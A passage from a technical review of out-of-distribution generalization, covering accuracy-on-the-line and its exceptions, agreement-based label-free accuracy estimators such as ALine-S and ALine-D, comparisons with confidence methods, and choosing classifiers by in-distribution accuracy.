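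Suppose two linear classifiers have ID accuracies of 90% and 92%, or 1.28 and 1.41 on the probit scale. The second trained for longer, so it learned more of the real signal but also fit more of the wrong labels. It gives each of 1,000 nuisance features a weight of 0.01, while the first gives each a weight of 0.001. Both classifiers' scores have a standard deviation of one within each class. If the shift moves every nuisance feature by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, the first classifier loses 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.1 on the probit scale, and the second loses 1. Their OOD accuracies are then 88% and 66%, so the ranking reverses.

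In this example, the change in ranking depends on the direction of the shift. If the features moved by the same amount in random directions, the effects would mostly cancel. The second classifier would typically gain or lose only about 0.03, and the order would stay the same. The same cancellation keeps classifiers near the line in Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model. Label noise makes a model vulnerable, but the shift also has to line up with the model's learned weights to change the ranking.

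### Curves and hidden subgroups

A trend can change direction. Teney and colleagues cite 2022 work by Liang and colleagues, who compared models' accuracies on different subpopulations of the same data. The relation was curved, with a negative correlation among models on one side of a turning point and a positive correlation among those on the other.

Models would produce such a curve if they learned a spurious feature before the real one. In the tumour example, colour gives the right label on 90% of the training hospitals' patches and the wrong label on the other 10%. The table shows an invented model's accuracy on all the patches and on that 10% as it trains.

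| Stage | Shape accuracy c | Reliance on colour w | All patches | Patches where colour misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Has learned colour | 50% | 0.8 | 82% | 10% |
| Has learned shape | 90% | 0.3 | 90% | 63% |

The trend fell among models between the first two stages and rose among later models, so testing only one of these groups would miss the reversal. On Camelyon17, the trend rose first and then fell. In both cases, a line fitted to one part of the range cannot predict the other part.

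Miller and colleagues found a milder problem of this kind with ImageNet models. On ImageNetV2 and on sketches, weak classical methods such as nearest neighbours lie fairly close to the line for standard networks. They lie farther from it on ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and one set of video frames.

A rising line for a whole test set can also hide a falling one for part of it. Suppose that on 60% of the shifted images, accuracy falls by half a point for each point of ID accuracy, and that on the other 40% it rises by two points. The slope for the whole set is

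0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5

A model with ten more points of ID accuracy then scores five points higher on the whole set but five points lower on most of the images. Salaudeen and colleagues found subsets where accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, which shows that this can happen with real benchmarks.

Such subsets can arise by chance. Even if the models' success on an image is unrelated to their ID accuracy, the measured correlation is negative about half the time, so collecting enough of these images produces a falling trend on the models used to select them. A subset is stronger evidence of a real effect if the trend also appears in models that weren't used in the selection, as it did for CIFAR-10-Neg, and if its images have something recognizable in common.

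Researchers use domain generalization benchmarks to test whether methods for removing spurious correlations improve OOD accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that most popular benchmarks are unsuitable for this purpose. If a shift lowered the accuracy of models that rely on spurious correlations, ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, but on most of these benchmarks they do.

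The formula for the tumour example supports this argument only if the tested models differ in how much they rely on the cue. If they all rely on colour for half the patches, they lie exactly on a rising line 40 points below the diagonal. A new method that ignored colour would avoid this loss and score higher on the benchmark. A tight line could mean that the shift is harmless or that the tested models share a weakness. Testing a model known to ignore the cue would show which is true.

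### Measurements that create or hide a trend

Whether researchers see a line can depend on how they split their data. The first version of iWildCam assigned photographs from the same cameras at random to the training set and the ID test set. The cameras shoot in bursts, so many test images were nearly identical to training images. With this split, Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation between ID and OOD performance, and the pretrained models formed a nearly vertical line. The iWildCam results given earlier in this report come from a later version that separates training and test images by date. Some training settings also differed between the two experiments, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split is the main cause of the difference in results.

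Camelyon17 may have a similar weakness. Its ID test patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so a model can score well on the ID test by learning the peculiarities of those slides. An ID test on new slides from the same hospitals might predict OOD accuracy better.

A line can also appear where there is no useful relation. *Data Curation Matters* describes such a case with census data, where models predict whether a working adult in the United States earns more than $50,000 a year. The study trained 934 model configurations on data from California and tested them on four other states and Puerto Rico. It then repeated the training after a language model had turned each row of the table into a list of numbers, called an embedding.

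Many models trained on embeddings predicted the same label for every person. In one group of models tested on Puerto Rico, about 62% of the configurations did this completely or almost completely. Models that always predict a given label all have the same pair of accuracies, equal to the share of people with that label in each population, so they fall on one point of the plot. R² for the whole Puerto Rico group was much higher than for the same configurations trained on the original table, although the models that still worked showed no linear relation between the two accuracies.

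Suppose 60 of 100 models have collapsed to an ID accuracy of 60% and an OOD accuracy of 90%. The other 40 average 80% ID and 75% OOD, with standard deviations of 2 and 4 points and no correlation between the two accuracies. R² for all 100 models is about 0.88, but the fitted line reflects only the difference between the two groups, so it is useless for choosing among the 40 models that work.

Measuring performance by accuracy makes the problem worse. Most people in the Puerto Rico data earn less than $50,000, so models that always predict the lower income seem to be among the best. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. Averaging it over both classes exposes some of these failures, but it still gave misleading correlations in this study.

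In the benchmark *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask vision-language models whether an image contains a given object. They used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to divide the questions. If both models rate the object as a poor match for the image, the question goes into the hard OOD set. If only one does, it goes into the simple OOD set, and if neither does, it goes into the ID set.

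The main comparison is between one model's accuracies on the different sets. All ten models lose about 22 to 33 points of accuracy on the hard set, but this isn't evidence against collinearity, because losses of this size are compatible with a perfect line. Comparing the published accuracies across models gives an R² of 0.54 and a Kendall's tau of 0.56 between the ID set and the simple set. Between the ID set and the hard set, R² is 0.05 and tau is 0.07, so the ranking on one is almost unrelated to the ranking on the other.

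Sampling error cannot explain this, since the hard set has about 18,000 questions and the models' accuracies on it range from 58% to 69%. The models' similar ID accuracies explain some of it, since seven of the ten are between 90.3% and 92.8%. The wording of the question also matters. When Lin and colleagues asked for step-by-step analysis, InternVL2's accuracy on the hard set rose from 59%, the second lowest, to 69%, higher than any other model's accuracy with the plain question.

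The ID images also don't come from a training set shared by the ten models, and the hard questions were selected using CLIP and BLIP-2. As with ImageNet-A, a test set selected by the failures of certain models may not preserve the ranking of others. The result is a reason for caution when using an average score to choose a vision-language model for difficult objects, but it provides little evidence about natural shifts.

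### How common the exceptions are

Miller and colleagues found positive trends in their own survey and cite studies that found linear trends in object detection, language processing and magnetic resonance imaging. Of the three shifts from real applications that they examined in detail, only Camelyon17 had no clear trend for any large group of models. Wenzel and colleagues saw no falling line on any dataset, and two of Teney and colleagues' additional datasets have mostly rising trends.

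This is good evidence that rising trends are more common among the shifts that researchers study. We don't know how common they are among the shifts that users encounter, because nobody has drawn a random sample of those. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common inverse trends are either. They do show that the absence of inverse trends from earlier surveys is weaker evidence of their rarity than it seemed, because most surveys did not include the models that would reveal them.

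Teney and colleagues suggest informally that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Mild shifts give rising lines, larger ones give vertical lines or no clear trend, still larger ones give falling lines, and under the most severe shifts every model fails. The satellite images do not fit this well, since the shift is large and the line is precise. The tumour example suggests that size matters less than whether the shift makes a cue less reliable than the alternatives, and whether the models differ in how much they use that cue. A large shift may leave the useful cues intact, while a change of stain that a person would hardly notice may disrupt them.

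More training data of the same kind would not necessarily help. If colour goes with tumour in 90% of the patches, a larger sample will have the same association. Data from additional hospitals could break it.

### Checks before relying on a ranking

Repeated training runs are the simplest check. If the OOD accuracies of repeated runs of one architecture have a standard deviation of ten points, which is plausible for Camelyon17, the average of five runs has a standard error of 4.5 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 6.3 points, so a gap of less than about 12 points between two architectures' averages could easily be chance. Plotting the epochs of each run separately also helps, because pooling the runs can hide a trade-off that each run shows.

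It helps to look at the raw points before calculating R². A cluster of models at a single point suggests that they have collapsed, and counting how often each model predicts each class will confirm it. If the test images are grouped, for example by slide, camera or patient, the number of groups is a better guide to the precision of the measured accuracy than the number of images.

Plotting accuracy by subgroup can show whether a model relies on a suspected cue, even without data from the new distribution. In the tumour example, a model's accuracy on training-hospital patches with misleading colour is c(1 − w). For models with w of 0, 0.5 and 1, this is 80%, 40% and 0%, while their overall ID accuracies are 80%, 85% and 90%. Subgroup accuracy therefore ranks the models in the same order as accuracy at the new hospital, which is the reverse of their order by overall ID accuracy. This method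 works only for cues that someone has thought of and can label. For unknown cues, one needs labelled examples from the new distribution or an indirect sign such as agreement between models.

One way to look for unknown cues is to train models to rely on different features. This takes fairly little compute if only the final layer changes, as in Teney and colleagues' experiment, but the search then covers only features that the network already computes. With a modest number of labelled examples from the new distribution, one can plot the models' OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy. If the points lie on a rising line, they give more reason to trust the ranking by ID accuracy than a line through ordinary models alone. If OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, the model with the highest ID accuracy will be a poor choice for the new distribution.

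The trade-off may be avoidable even when the trend is falling. According to Teney and colleagues, the best methods on Camelyon17 use additional knowledge about the task and exceed both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in the experiment.

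## Estimating accuracy without labels from agreement between classifiers

Given the slope and intercept of the accuracy line, we can estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. But fitting the line requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution, and someone who has those could measure the OOD accuracy directly. Unlabelled examples are usually much easier to get. For example, a hospital considering a tumour classifier already has plenty of its own slides, but paying pathologists to mark the tumours is expensive.

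Agreement is the share of examples on which two classifiers give the same prediction, so measuring it requires no labels. When Baek and colleagues plotted the out-of-distribution agreement of pairs of neural networks against their in-distribution agreement, the points often fell on almost the same line as the accuracies of individual networks. One can therefore fit a line to the agreement and use it to estimate a network's out-of-distribution accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy.

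### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek and colleagues compared the two lines on more than 20 shifts, using hundreds of independently trained networks and the probit scale for both quantities. They report three properties, which together they call agreement-on-the-line:

- If ID and OOD accuracy have a strong linear relation (an R² of at least 0.95), so do ID and OOD agreement.
- The two lines then have almost the same slope and intercept.
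- If the relation between the accuracies is weak (an R² of at most 0.75), the relation between the agreements is weak too.

The table gives some of their fits.

| Shift | Accuracy slope | Accuracy intercept | Accuracy R² | Agreement slope | Agreement intercept | Agreement R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | 0.999 | 0.857 | −0.205 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839 | −0.226 | 0.996 |
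| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | 0.997 | 0.972 | −0.274 | 0.993 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.952 | −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954 | −0.121 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411 | −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.226 |

On these shifts, agreement correctly indicates whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. A user with only unlabelled images from the new hospital in Camelyon17 would find a low R² for agreement (0.226) and know not to trust a ranking of classifiers by ID accuracy.

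Baek and colleagues checked whether the slopes match by drawing 1,000 random subsets of ten models for each of the six shifts with a strong relation. The 95% interval for the difference in slope excluded zero only for CIFAR-10.2. This test would miss small differences, because ten models give only a rough estimate of a slope. It also did not cover the intercepts.

The agreement line seemed to match the accuracy line only for neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, older methods such as kernel machines and random forests fall on the same accuracy line as neural networks. For pairs of models within several of these older families, ID and OOD agreement are also linearly related, but with a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line. A good linear fit for agreement therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate of accuracy, and someone without OOD labels can't check whether the two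 lines match.

### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues turned the pattern into two estimators. The simpler one, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Measure each model's ID accuracy on labelled data, and measure the ID and OOD agreement of every pair of models.
2. Find the slope a and intercept b that best fit Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b across the pairs.
3. Estimate each model's OOD accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b).

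A model with 60% ID accuracy on the FMoW satellite images has an accuracy of 0.253 on the probit scale. The agreement line predicts an OOD accuracy of 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, or 54.8%. The accuracy line, which a user without OOD labels would not have, gives 53.1%. The two slopes are almost identical, so nearly all of the 1.7-point error comes from the intercept.

The estimate is worse on CIFAR-10.2. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line gives 87.6% and the accuracy line gives 83.6%, so ALine-S overestimates the accuracy by four points. The model's error rate is about a third higher than estimated.

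The estimates also tend to be too high. On all six shifts with a strong relation, the agreement line is above the accuracy line wherever ID accuracy exceeds about 62%, so an estimate from these lines would have overstated accuracy, though usually by only one or two points.

ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two models with equal ID accuracy, even if one of them starts to disagree with all the others after the shift. ALine-D uses this information. If accuracy and agreement have the same slope and intercept, then for any two models h and h′, the intercept cancels and

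½ [Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of h) + Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of h′)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a · {½ [Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of h) + Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy of h′)] − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)}

The right-hand side can be computed without OOD labels. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 such equations and n unknown OOD accuracies, and ALine-D solves for the accuracies by least squares. A unique solution requires at least three models.

One can solve these equations by hand. On the probit scale, the ALine-D estimate for a model is its ALine-S estimate plus

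2(n − 1)/(n − 2) × (average residual of the pairs that include the model)

where the residuals are distances from the agreement line. For a large collection, the correction is about twice the average residual. Suppose there are 20 satellite-image models, and the pairs that include our 60% model are on average 0.05 below the line. ALine-D then lowers its estimate by 0.106, from 54.8% to 50.6%.

ALine-D allows each model its own distance from the line, which helps explain why it can work better than ALine-S when the accuracies are not collinear. It also assumes that a model is less accurate if it disagrees with the others more than expected, which is reasonable if the others are mostly right.

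### Comparison with methods based on confidence

Most other methods use a classifier's confidence, the probability it gives its top answer. The simplest method estimates accuracy as the average confidence on the shifted examples. Networks are often overconfident, so a second method starts from the ID accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence from the ID data to the shifted data.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues published in 2022, is usually better than either. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of ID examples below it equals the model's ID error rate. The estimated OOD accuracy is the share of shifted examples above that threshold. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, 10% of the ID examples are below the threshold. If 25% of the shifted examples are below it, the estimated OOD accuracy is 75%. Baek and colleagues tested a version that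 replaces top-answer confidence with a score based on all the predicted probabilities.

They also included the oldest method, which uses the OOD agreement of two models as its estimate of their average OOD accuracy, without fitting a line. The table gives the mean absolute error of each method in percentage points.

| Shift | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
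| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| FMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 7.35 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 6.79 |

Where accuracy-on-the-line holds, ALine-D and ATC are about equally good, though ATC is clearly better on ImageNetV2. ATC is also simpler to use because it needs only the model being evaluated. Its main weakness is that it estimates accuracy poorly for models with low OOD accuracy, for which ALine-D's estimates remained accurate.

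ALine-D has a much larger advantage on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where its assumptions fail. Baek and colleagues say that it outperforms the other methods there too, but on iWildCam average confidence had a slightly smaller error (4.46 points). An estimate that is off by five points on average is also not very useful on these shifts.

About 340 random labelled examples are enough to estimate a model's accuracy with an average error of 2.06 percentage points if the model is 65% accurate. Matching ALine-D's average error takes about 940 labelled examples on FMoW for a model with 53% accuracy, and about 40 on Camelyon17 for a model with 75% accuracy, or more if many come from the same slide. Where it is possible to label a few hundred examples, doing so is safer than relying on agreement, and the same labels can be used for every model.

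ALine-D worked well with fewer than 15 models on the three shifts where Baek and colleagues varied the number, and adding more did not always help. The models can also come from a single training run. When Baek and colleagues used networks saved at intervals during training, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 points on ImageNetV2.

### Agreement in calibrated ensembles

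Agreement between two models has no obvious connection to their accuracy. Two models with error rates of 10% may disagree on between 0% and 20% of examples, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal found that networks trained on separate samples of the same data disagree about as often as each of them is wrong, so two networks with 10% error would disagree on about 10% of examples.

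*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the same result for two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. Sharing training data made their mistakes only slightly more similar, and their error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate.

Jiang and colleagues traced the near-equality of agreement and accuracy to calibration. Suppose one network is trained many times with different seeds, and let pₖ be the share of runs that answer k for a given image. These shares are the ensemble's predicted class probabilities. Let qₖ be the frequency of label k among images with the same shares. On these images, two random runs agree with probability Σ pₖ², and a random run is right with probability Σ pₖqₖ. If the ensemble is calibrated, qₖ equals pₖ and the two sums are equal.

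For example, suppose that for some images, 70% of the runs answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". Two runs then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If 70% of these images show cats and the rest show dogs, a random run is also right with probability 0.58. If only half of them show cats, a run is right with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50, so agreement overestimates accuracy by eight percentage points.

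The theorem holds if, over all classes together, answers to which the ensemble gives probability q are right a fraction q of the time. The ensemble need not be calibrated for each class separately. The theorem also holds on shifted data if the ensemble is still calibrated there. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches with the same seven classes. For pretrained networks, disagreement was close to the error rate in nine of the twelve pairings of a training style with a different test style.

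Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, simplified the proof and objected to its use. In their version, the expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities, so it is correct if those probabilities are. But checking the probabilities on a new distribution requires labels, which the method was supposed to avoid. Jiang and colleagues added this point about circularity to the final version of their paper. Kirsch and Gal also found that ensembles are less well calibrated on examples where the members disagree more, even without a shift, so the estimate is least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when a user most needs it.

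Agreement-on-the-line does not follow from this theorem, which concerns repeated runs of one training procedure. Baek and colleagues also paired different architectures, and many of their pairs do not agree as often as they are right. Their method requires something weaker. Ignoring the probit scale, subtracting the agreement line from the accuracy line gives

(average OOD accuracy − OOD agreement) = a × (average ID accuracy − ID agreement)

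If two models have an average ID accuracy of 90% and agree on 88% of the ID examples, the gap between accuracy and agreement is two points. With a slope of 0.8, the gap has to be 1.6 points after the shift for ALine to be accurate. ALine can therefore work even when agreement is higher or lower than average accuracy, as long as the shift multiplies the gap by the slope.

### Agreement between linear classifiers

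*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) gives conditions for this to happen in the model with two Gaussian classes. It starts with a shift that only rescales the means or the noise. Under such a shift, every linear classifier falls exactly on a probit line through the origin.

Agreement also depends on the correlation ρ between the scores that the two classifiers give to examples of the same class. If ρ is zero, the classifiers make mistakes independently. The higher ρ is, the more their mistakes overlap. This shift leaves ρ unchanged, so one can calculate the agreement before and after the shift.

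In this example, two classifiers each have an ID accuracy of 84.1% and the slope is 0.7, so their true OOD accuracy is 75.8%. The last column shows the estimate a user would get from this pair's agreement and a line through the origin.

| Correlation ρ | ID agreement | OOD agreement if on the accuracy line | Actual OOD agreement | Estimated OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 70.8% |
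| 1/3 | 77.9% | 70.5% | 70.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 79.3% | 84.1% | 80.4% |

The estimate is accurate only when the classifiers are moderately correlated. Independent classifiers make the shift look worse than it is, and very similar ones make it look milder. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter find that the range of suitable correlations narrows and moves towards zero as the shift grows.

Trained classifiers can fall in this range because, in the theory, each one is a mixture of the best possible classifier and its own random starting weights. In many dimensions, the random parts of two classifiers are almost at right angles, so only the shared part makes them similar. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the correlation is close to x₁x₂/x*², where x₁ and x₂ are the probit values of the two ID accuracies and x* is that of the best classifier. The two classifiers in the table would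 have the ideal correlation of one third if the best classifier's ID accuracy were about 95.8%. On a harder task, where the best classifier is only a little better than they are, their correlation would be too high.

The argument also requires the inputs to vary in many directions. If a few directions account for most of the variation, the random parts overlap by different amounts from pair to pair, and the agreements scatter. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter tested this on 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10, using linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image features. On six of the corruptions, the linear relation was noticeably weaker for agreement than for accuracy. For Gaussian noise, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement. As the theory predicts, these six were the corruptions under which the variation in CLIP's features was most concentrated in a few directions.

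These failures are fairly harmless, because a weak agreement line only makes a user distrust a sound ranking. It would be worse if agreement followed a line and accuracy didn't. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter prove a bound meant to rule this out. If even one classifier is far from the accuracy line, the agreement of some pair of classifiers must be almost as far from that line. With a slope of 0.7, a best accuracy of 99% and a stray classifier at 84.1%, the pair's distance from the line is at least 86% of the stray classifier's.

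The bound offers limited protection. Other effects of the shift on agreement could cancel this one, and the proof assumes that the collection includes the best possible classifier. The bound also measures how far agreement is from the accuracy line. A user without labels doesn't know that line, and agreement could still closely fit a different one.

An earlier theory shows how this could happen. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) studied random-feature models, the networks with a fixed random hidden layer that Tripuraneni and colleagues had used, and measured squared error instead of accuracy. In these models, whether disagreement follows a line depends on how one defines disagreement, on the regularization and on whether the model has more hidden units than training examples. Even when disagreement does follow a line, the intercept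 can differ from that of the error line. The FMoW fits look like a mild case of this, because their slopes are nearly equal but their intercepts differ.

### When models share their errors

The intercepts differ greatly when a shift leads all the models to the same wrong answer. In an invented task with ten classes, models agree on ID examples exactly as often as they are right, and the shifted images are of three kinds. The table shows what happens for models with 90% ID accuracy.

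| Shifted images | Share | Each model is right | Two models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Unreadable, so models guess | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Misleading, with one common wrong answer | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 100% | 65% | 75% |

Agreement falls by 15 points, which looks like a normal response to a shift, but accuracy falls by 25. This ten-point gap is the same at every other ID accuracy. If ID accuracy is p percent, OOD accuracy is 0.7p + 2 and OOD agreement is 0.7p + 12. Both relations are perfectly linear with the same slope, so the check that Baek and colleagues recommend does not detect the problem. Every estimate is too high by the share of misleading images, which is ten points in this case.

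The problem is worse if one model is robust. Suppose it also has 90% ID accuracy but classifies all the misleading images correctly. Its OOD accuracy is 75%, and it agrees with each of the others on 65% of the shifted images. With these numbers, ALine-D estimates an OOD accuracy of 75% for the ordinary models, whose true accuracy is 65%, and 54% for the robust one. The method ranks the best model last because disagreeing with the majority lowers a model's estimated accuracy.

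Nobody has shown that real collections fail this badly, but Kim and colleagues found that language models often share wrong answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tested two methods that estimate the accuracy of language models without labels. The estimates ranked the models almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97), but both methods overestimated every model's accuracy, one by an average of 14 percentage points and the other by 10. Shared wrong answers would inflate the estimates, although other flaws in the methods could contribute.

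The estimates preserved the ranking there because they were too high by a similar amount for every model. Such errors may not matter to a user who only wants to choose between the models, but an error of ten points can change the decision about whether any of them is good enough to use.

### Several classifiers from one foundation model

Shared errors are a particular concern with foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Someone evaluating one may have no other models to compare it with. Fine-tuning it several times produces more models, but they all start from the same weights and change little.

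Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways to make the copies differ: giving the final layer (the head) different random starting weights, showing the training examples in a different order, and training each copy on a different random tenth of the data. They changed only one of these at a time and varied the length of training to get a range of accuracies. For images, they trained only a new final layer on top of CLIP. For text, they fine-tuned all the weights of two language models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M.

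With all three methods, ID and OOD agreement had a strong linear relation on the shifts where ID and OOD accuracy did. But only random heads reliably gave an agreement line close to the accuracy line. Varying the data or its order instead gave a line closer to the diagonal, where ID and OOD agreement are equal. Those copies kept agreeing on the shifted examples although their accuracy fell, much as in the invented task.

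The table shows the resulting errors of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score, so an error of 10% for a model with a score of 60 means six points. These percentages are not comparable with the errors in points given above.

| What differs between copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | SNLI (sentence pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights of the head | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
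| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

This result is useful because starting the head from random weights requires nothing extra. It is also slightly surprising, because Jiang and colleagues had found that for networks trained from scratch, different training data make the models differ most. Saxena and colleagues have no theory of why the head matters so much after light fine-tuning. They suggest that the source of variety matters less as training moves the weights further from their starting point, and the smaller differences for the fully fine-tuned language models fit this.

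With random heads, linear classifiers on CLIP features have matching accuracy and agreement lines. Baek and colleagues had first thought that only deep networks trained as a whole had them. Linear classifiers on raw pixels lack matching lines, which suggests that the features matter as well as the type of classifier.

A collection can also combine different foundation models. This is risky for images, because models with different pretraining data may follow different accuracy lines. Saxena and colleagues found that language models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families all followed one line on question answering and text classification, and that their agreement followed it too. These models date from 2023 or earlier and were trained on fairly similar text. The result may not extend to newer models, especially since Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the pretraining text shifts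 the curve relating one loss to another.

On collections of models with varied heads and, for text, varied base models, ALine was generally more accurate than the confidence methods. For questions on Reddit posts, the error was 3.6% for ALine-D and 19.1% for ATC. ATC was better on ImageNetV2, with an error of 3.0% against 8.4% for ALine. The comparison favours ALine because Saxena and colleagues left out shifts on which agreement had an R² of 0.95 or less. It also favours ALine on question answering, where the confidence methods had to estimate a different score because they have no natural version for the usual one.

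ALine-S had a smaller error than ALine-D on 12 of the 16 shifts in this comparison, the reverse of the earlier results. ALine-D's correction doubles the average residual of a model's pairs. If those residuals come from accidental similarity between copies rather than differences in accuracy, the correction adds error. ALine-S, the simpler method, therefore seems the better default for lightly fine-tuned models. Neither method works for foundation models without fine-tuning. Saxena and colleagues found that agreement could not reliably predict the zero-shot accuracy of different pretrained models.

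### Results on 29 shifted test sets

The studies so far tested each method on a few shifts, often with different models. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on the same 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods give a score that should rise with accuracy, rather than an estimate of accuracy. Yu and colleagues therefore measured Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and the models' true OOD accuracies, and called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

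| Shifted test set | Kind of shift | Agreement | ATC | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial corruption | 0.991 | 0.951 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | artificial corruption, most severe level | 0.933 | 0.933 | 4 |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs | 0.996 | 0.993 | 5 |
| ObjectNet | unusual viewpoints | 0.973 | 0.794 | 5 |
| FMoW | later years, other regions | 0.859 | 0.964 | 4 |
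| CIFAR-10.2 | new photographs | 0.807 | 0.780 | 4 |
| iWildCam | new cameras | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that fooled a classifier | 0.197 | 0.503 | 1 |
| CelebA | hair colour, for the rarest group of faces | 0.162 | 0.392 | 0 |
| CheXpert | chest X-rays, for one group of patients | −0.530 | 0.052 | 1 |
| Camelyon17 | new hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 | 2 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method, and ATC was effective on 19. Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly work on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies used most, and generally fail on natural shifts. This conclusion is fair for the weaker methods but too pessimistic about agreement.

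Whether agreement fails depends more on misleading cues than on whether the shift is natural. Models that have learned the same false association will agree on the wrong answer. Agreement fails on all three datasets that test a group for which a common association does not hold. In CelebA, for example, most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, and the test is on blond men. When Yu and colleagues evaluated the PACS models on each class separately, agreement worked almost as well as on the whole dataset, so testing on a small group is not by itself the problem.

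The result for Camelyon17 means that choosing the model with the highest score would tend to select a poor one. Yet ALine-D had a smaller average error on that dataset than the confidence methods in Baek and colleagues' comparison. The two studies used different models, and an estimator can also be about right on average while ranking the models incorrectly.

Yu and colleagues also found that agreement ranked models better on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, than on ImageNet-R, although the ensemble was much worse calibrated on RxRx1. They infer that the method doesn't necessarily depend on calibration. This holds for ranking models, but the theorem of Jiang and colleagues is about the size of the error rate, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

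For the same reason, the benchmark provides little evidence of how much agreement contributes. If the slope is positive, ALine-S ranks models exactly by their ID accuracy, whatever else is true of the agreement line. A high rank correlation then shows only that ID accuracy ranks models well on that shift. ALine-D can change the order, but Yu and colleagues describe their agreement method in one place as agreement-on-the-line and in another as the equality between disagreement and error, so its exact form is unclear. Their ten methods do not include ranking by ID accuracy, so the results cannot show whether any of the ten would have chosen a better model than ID accuracy would.

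## Choosing and adapting one classifier with the help of another

Developers measure ID accuracy anyway, so choosing the candidate with the highest ID accuracy costs nothing extra. If the candidates lie near a rising line, this is a sensible default. How often it picks the better of two models depends on their gap in ID accuracy, g, the slope of the line, b, and the standard deviation of the residuals, s. If the residuals are normal and independent, the model with the higher ID accuracy is also better on the shifted data with probability

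Φ(b·g / (s√2))

| Slope | Scatter s (points) | Gap of 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 78% | 94% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1.1 | 2 | 58% | 65% | 78% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 64% | 76% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 54% | 57% | 64% | 76% |

The top row roughly matches ImageNetV2. With four times the scatter, the gap must be four times as large for the same confidence. If the slope is negative, as in the inverse trends, the probability drops below 50%, and a larger gap lowers it further.

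A wrong choice between close models often loses little OOD accuracy. In the top row with a gap of half a point, the choice is wrong 22% of the time, but the average loss over all choices, right and wrong, is less than 0.1 points. In the second row with a gap of one point, the average loss is about 0.7 points. Two near-copies of one model probably have similar residuals, which makes the choice between them safer than the table shows.

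### Labelling the examples on which two candidates disagree

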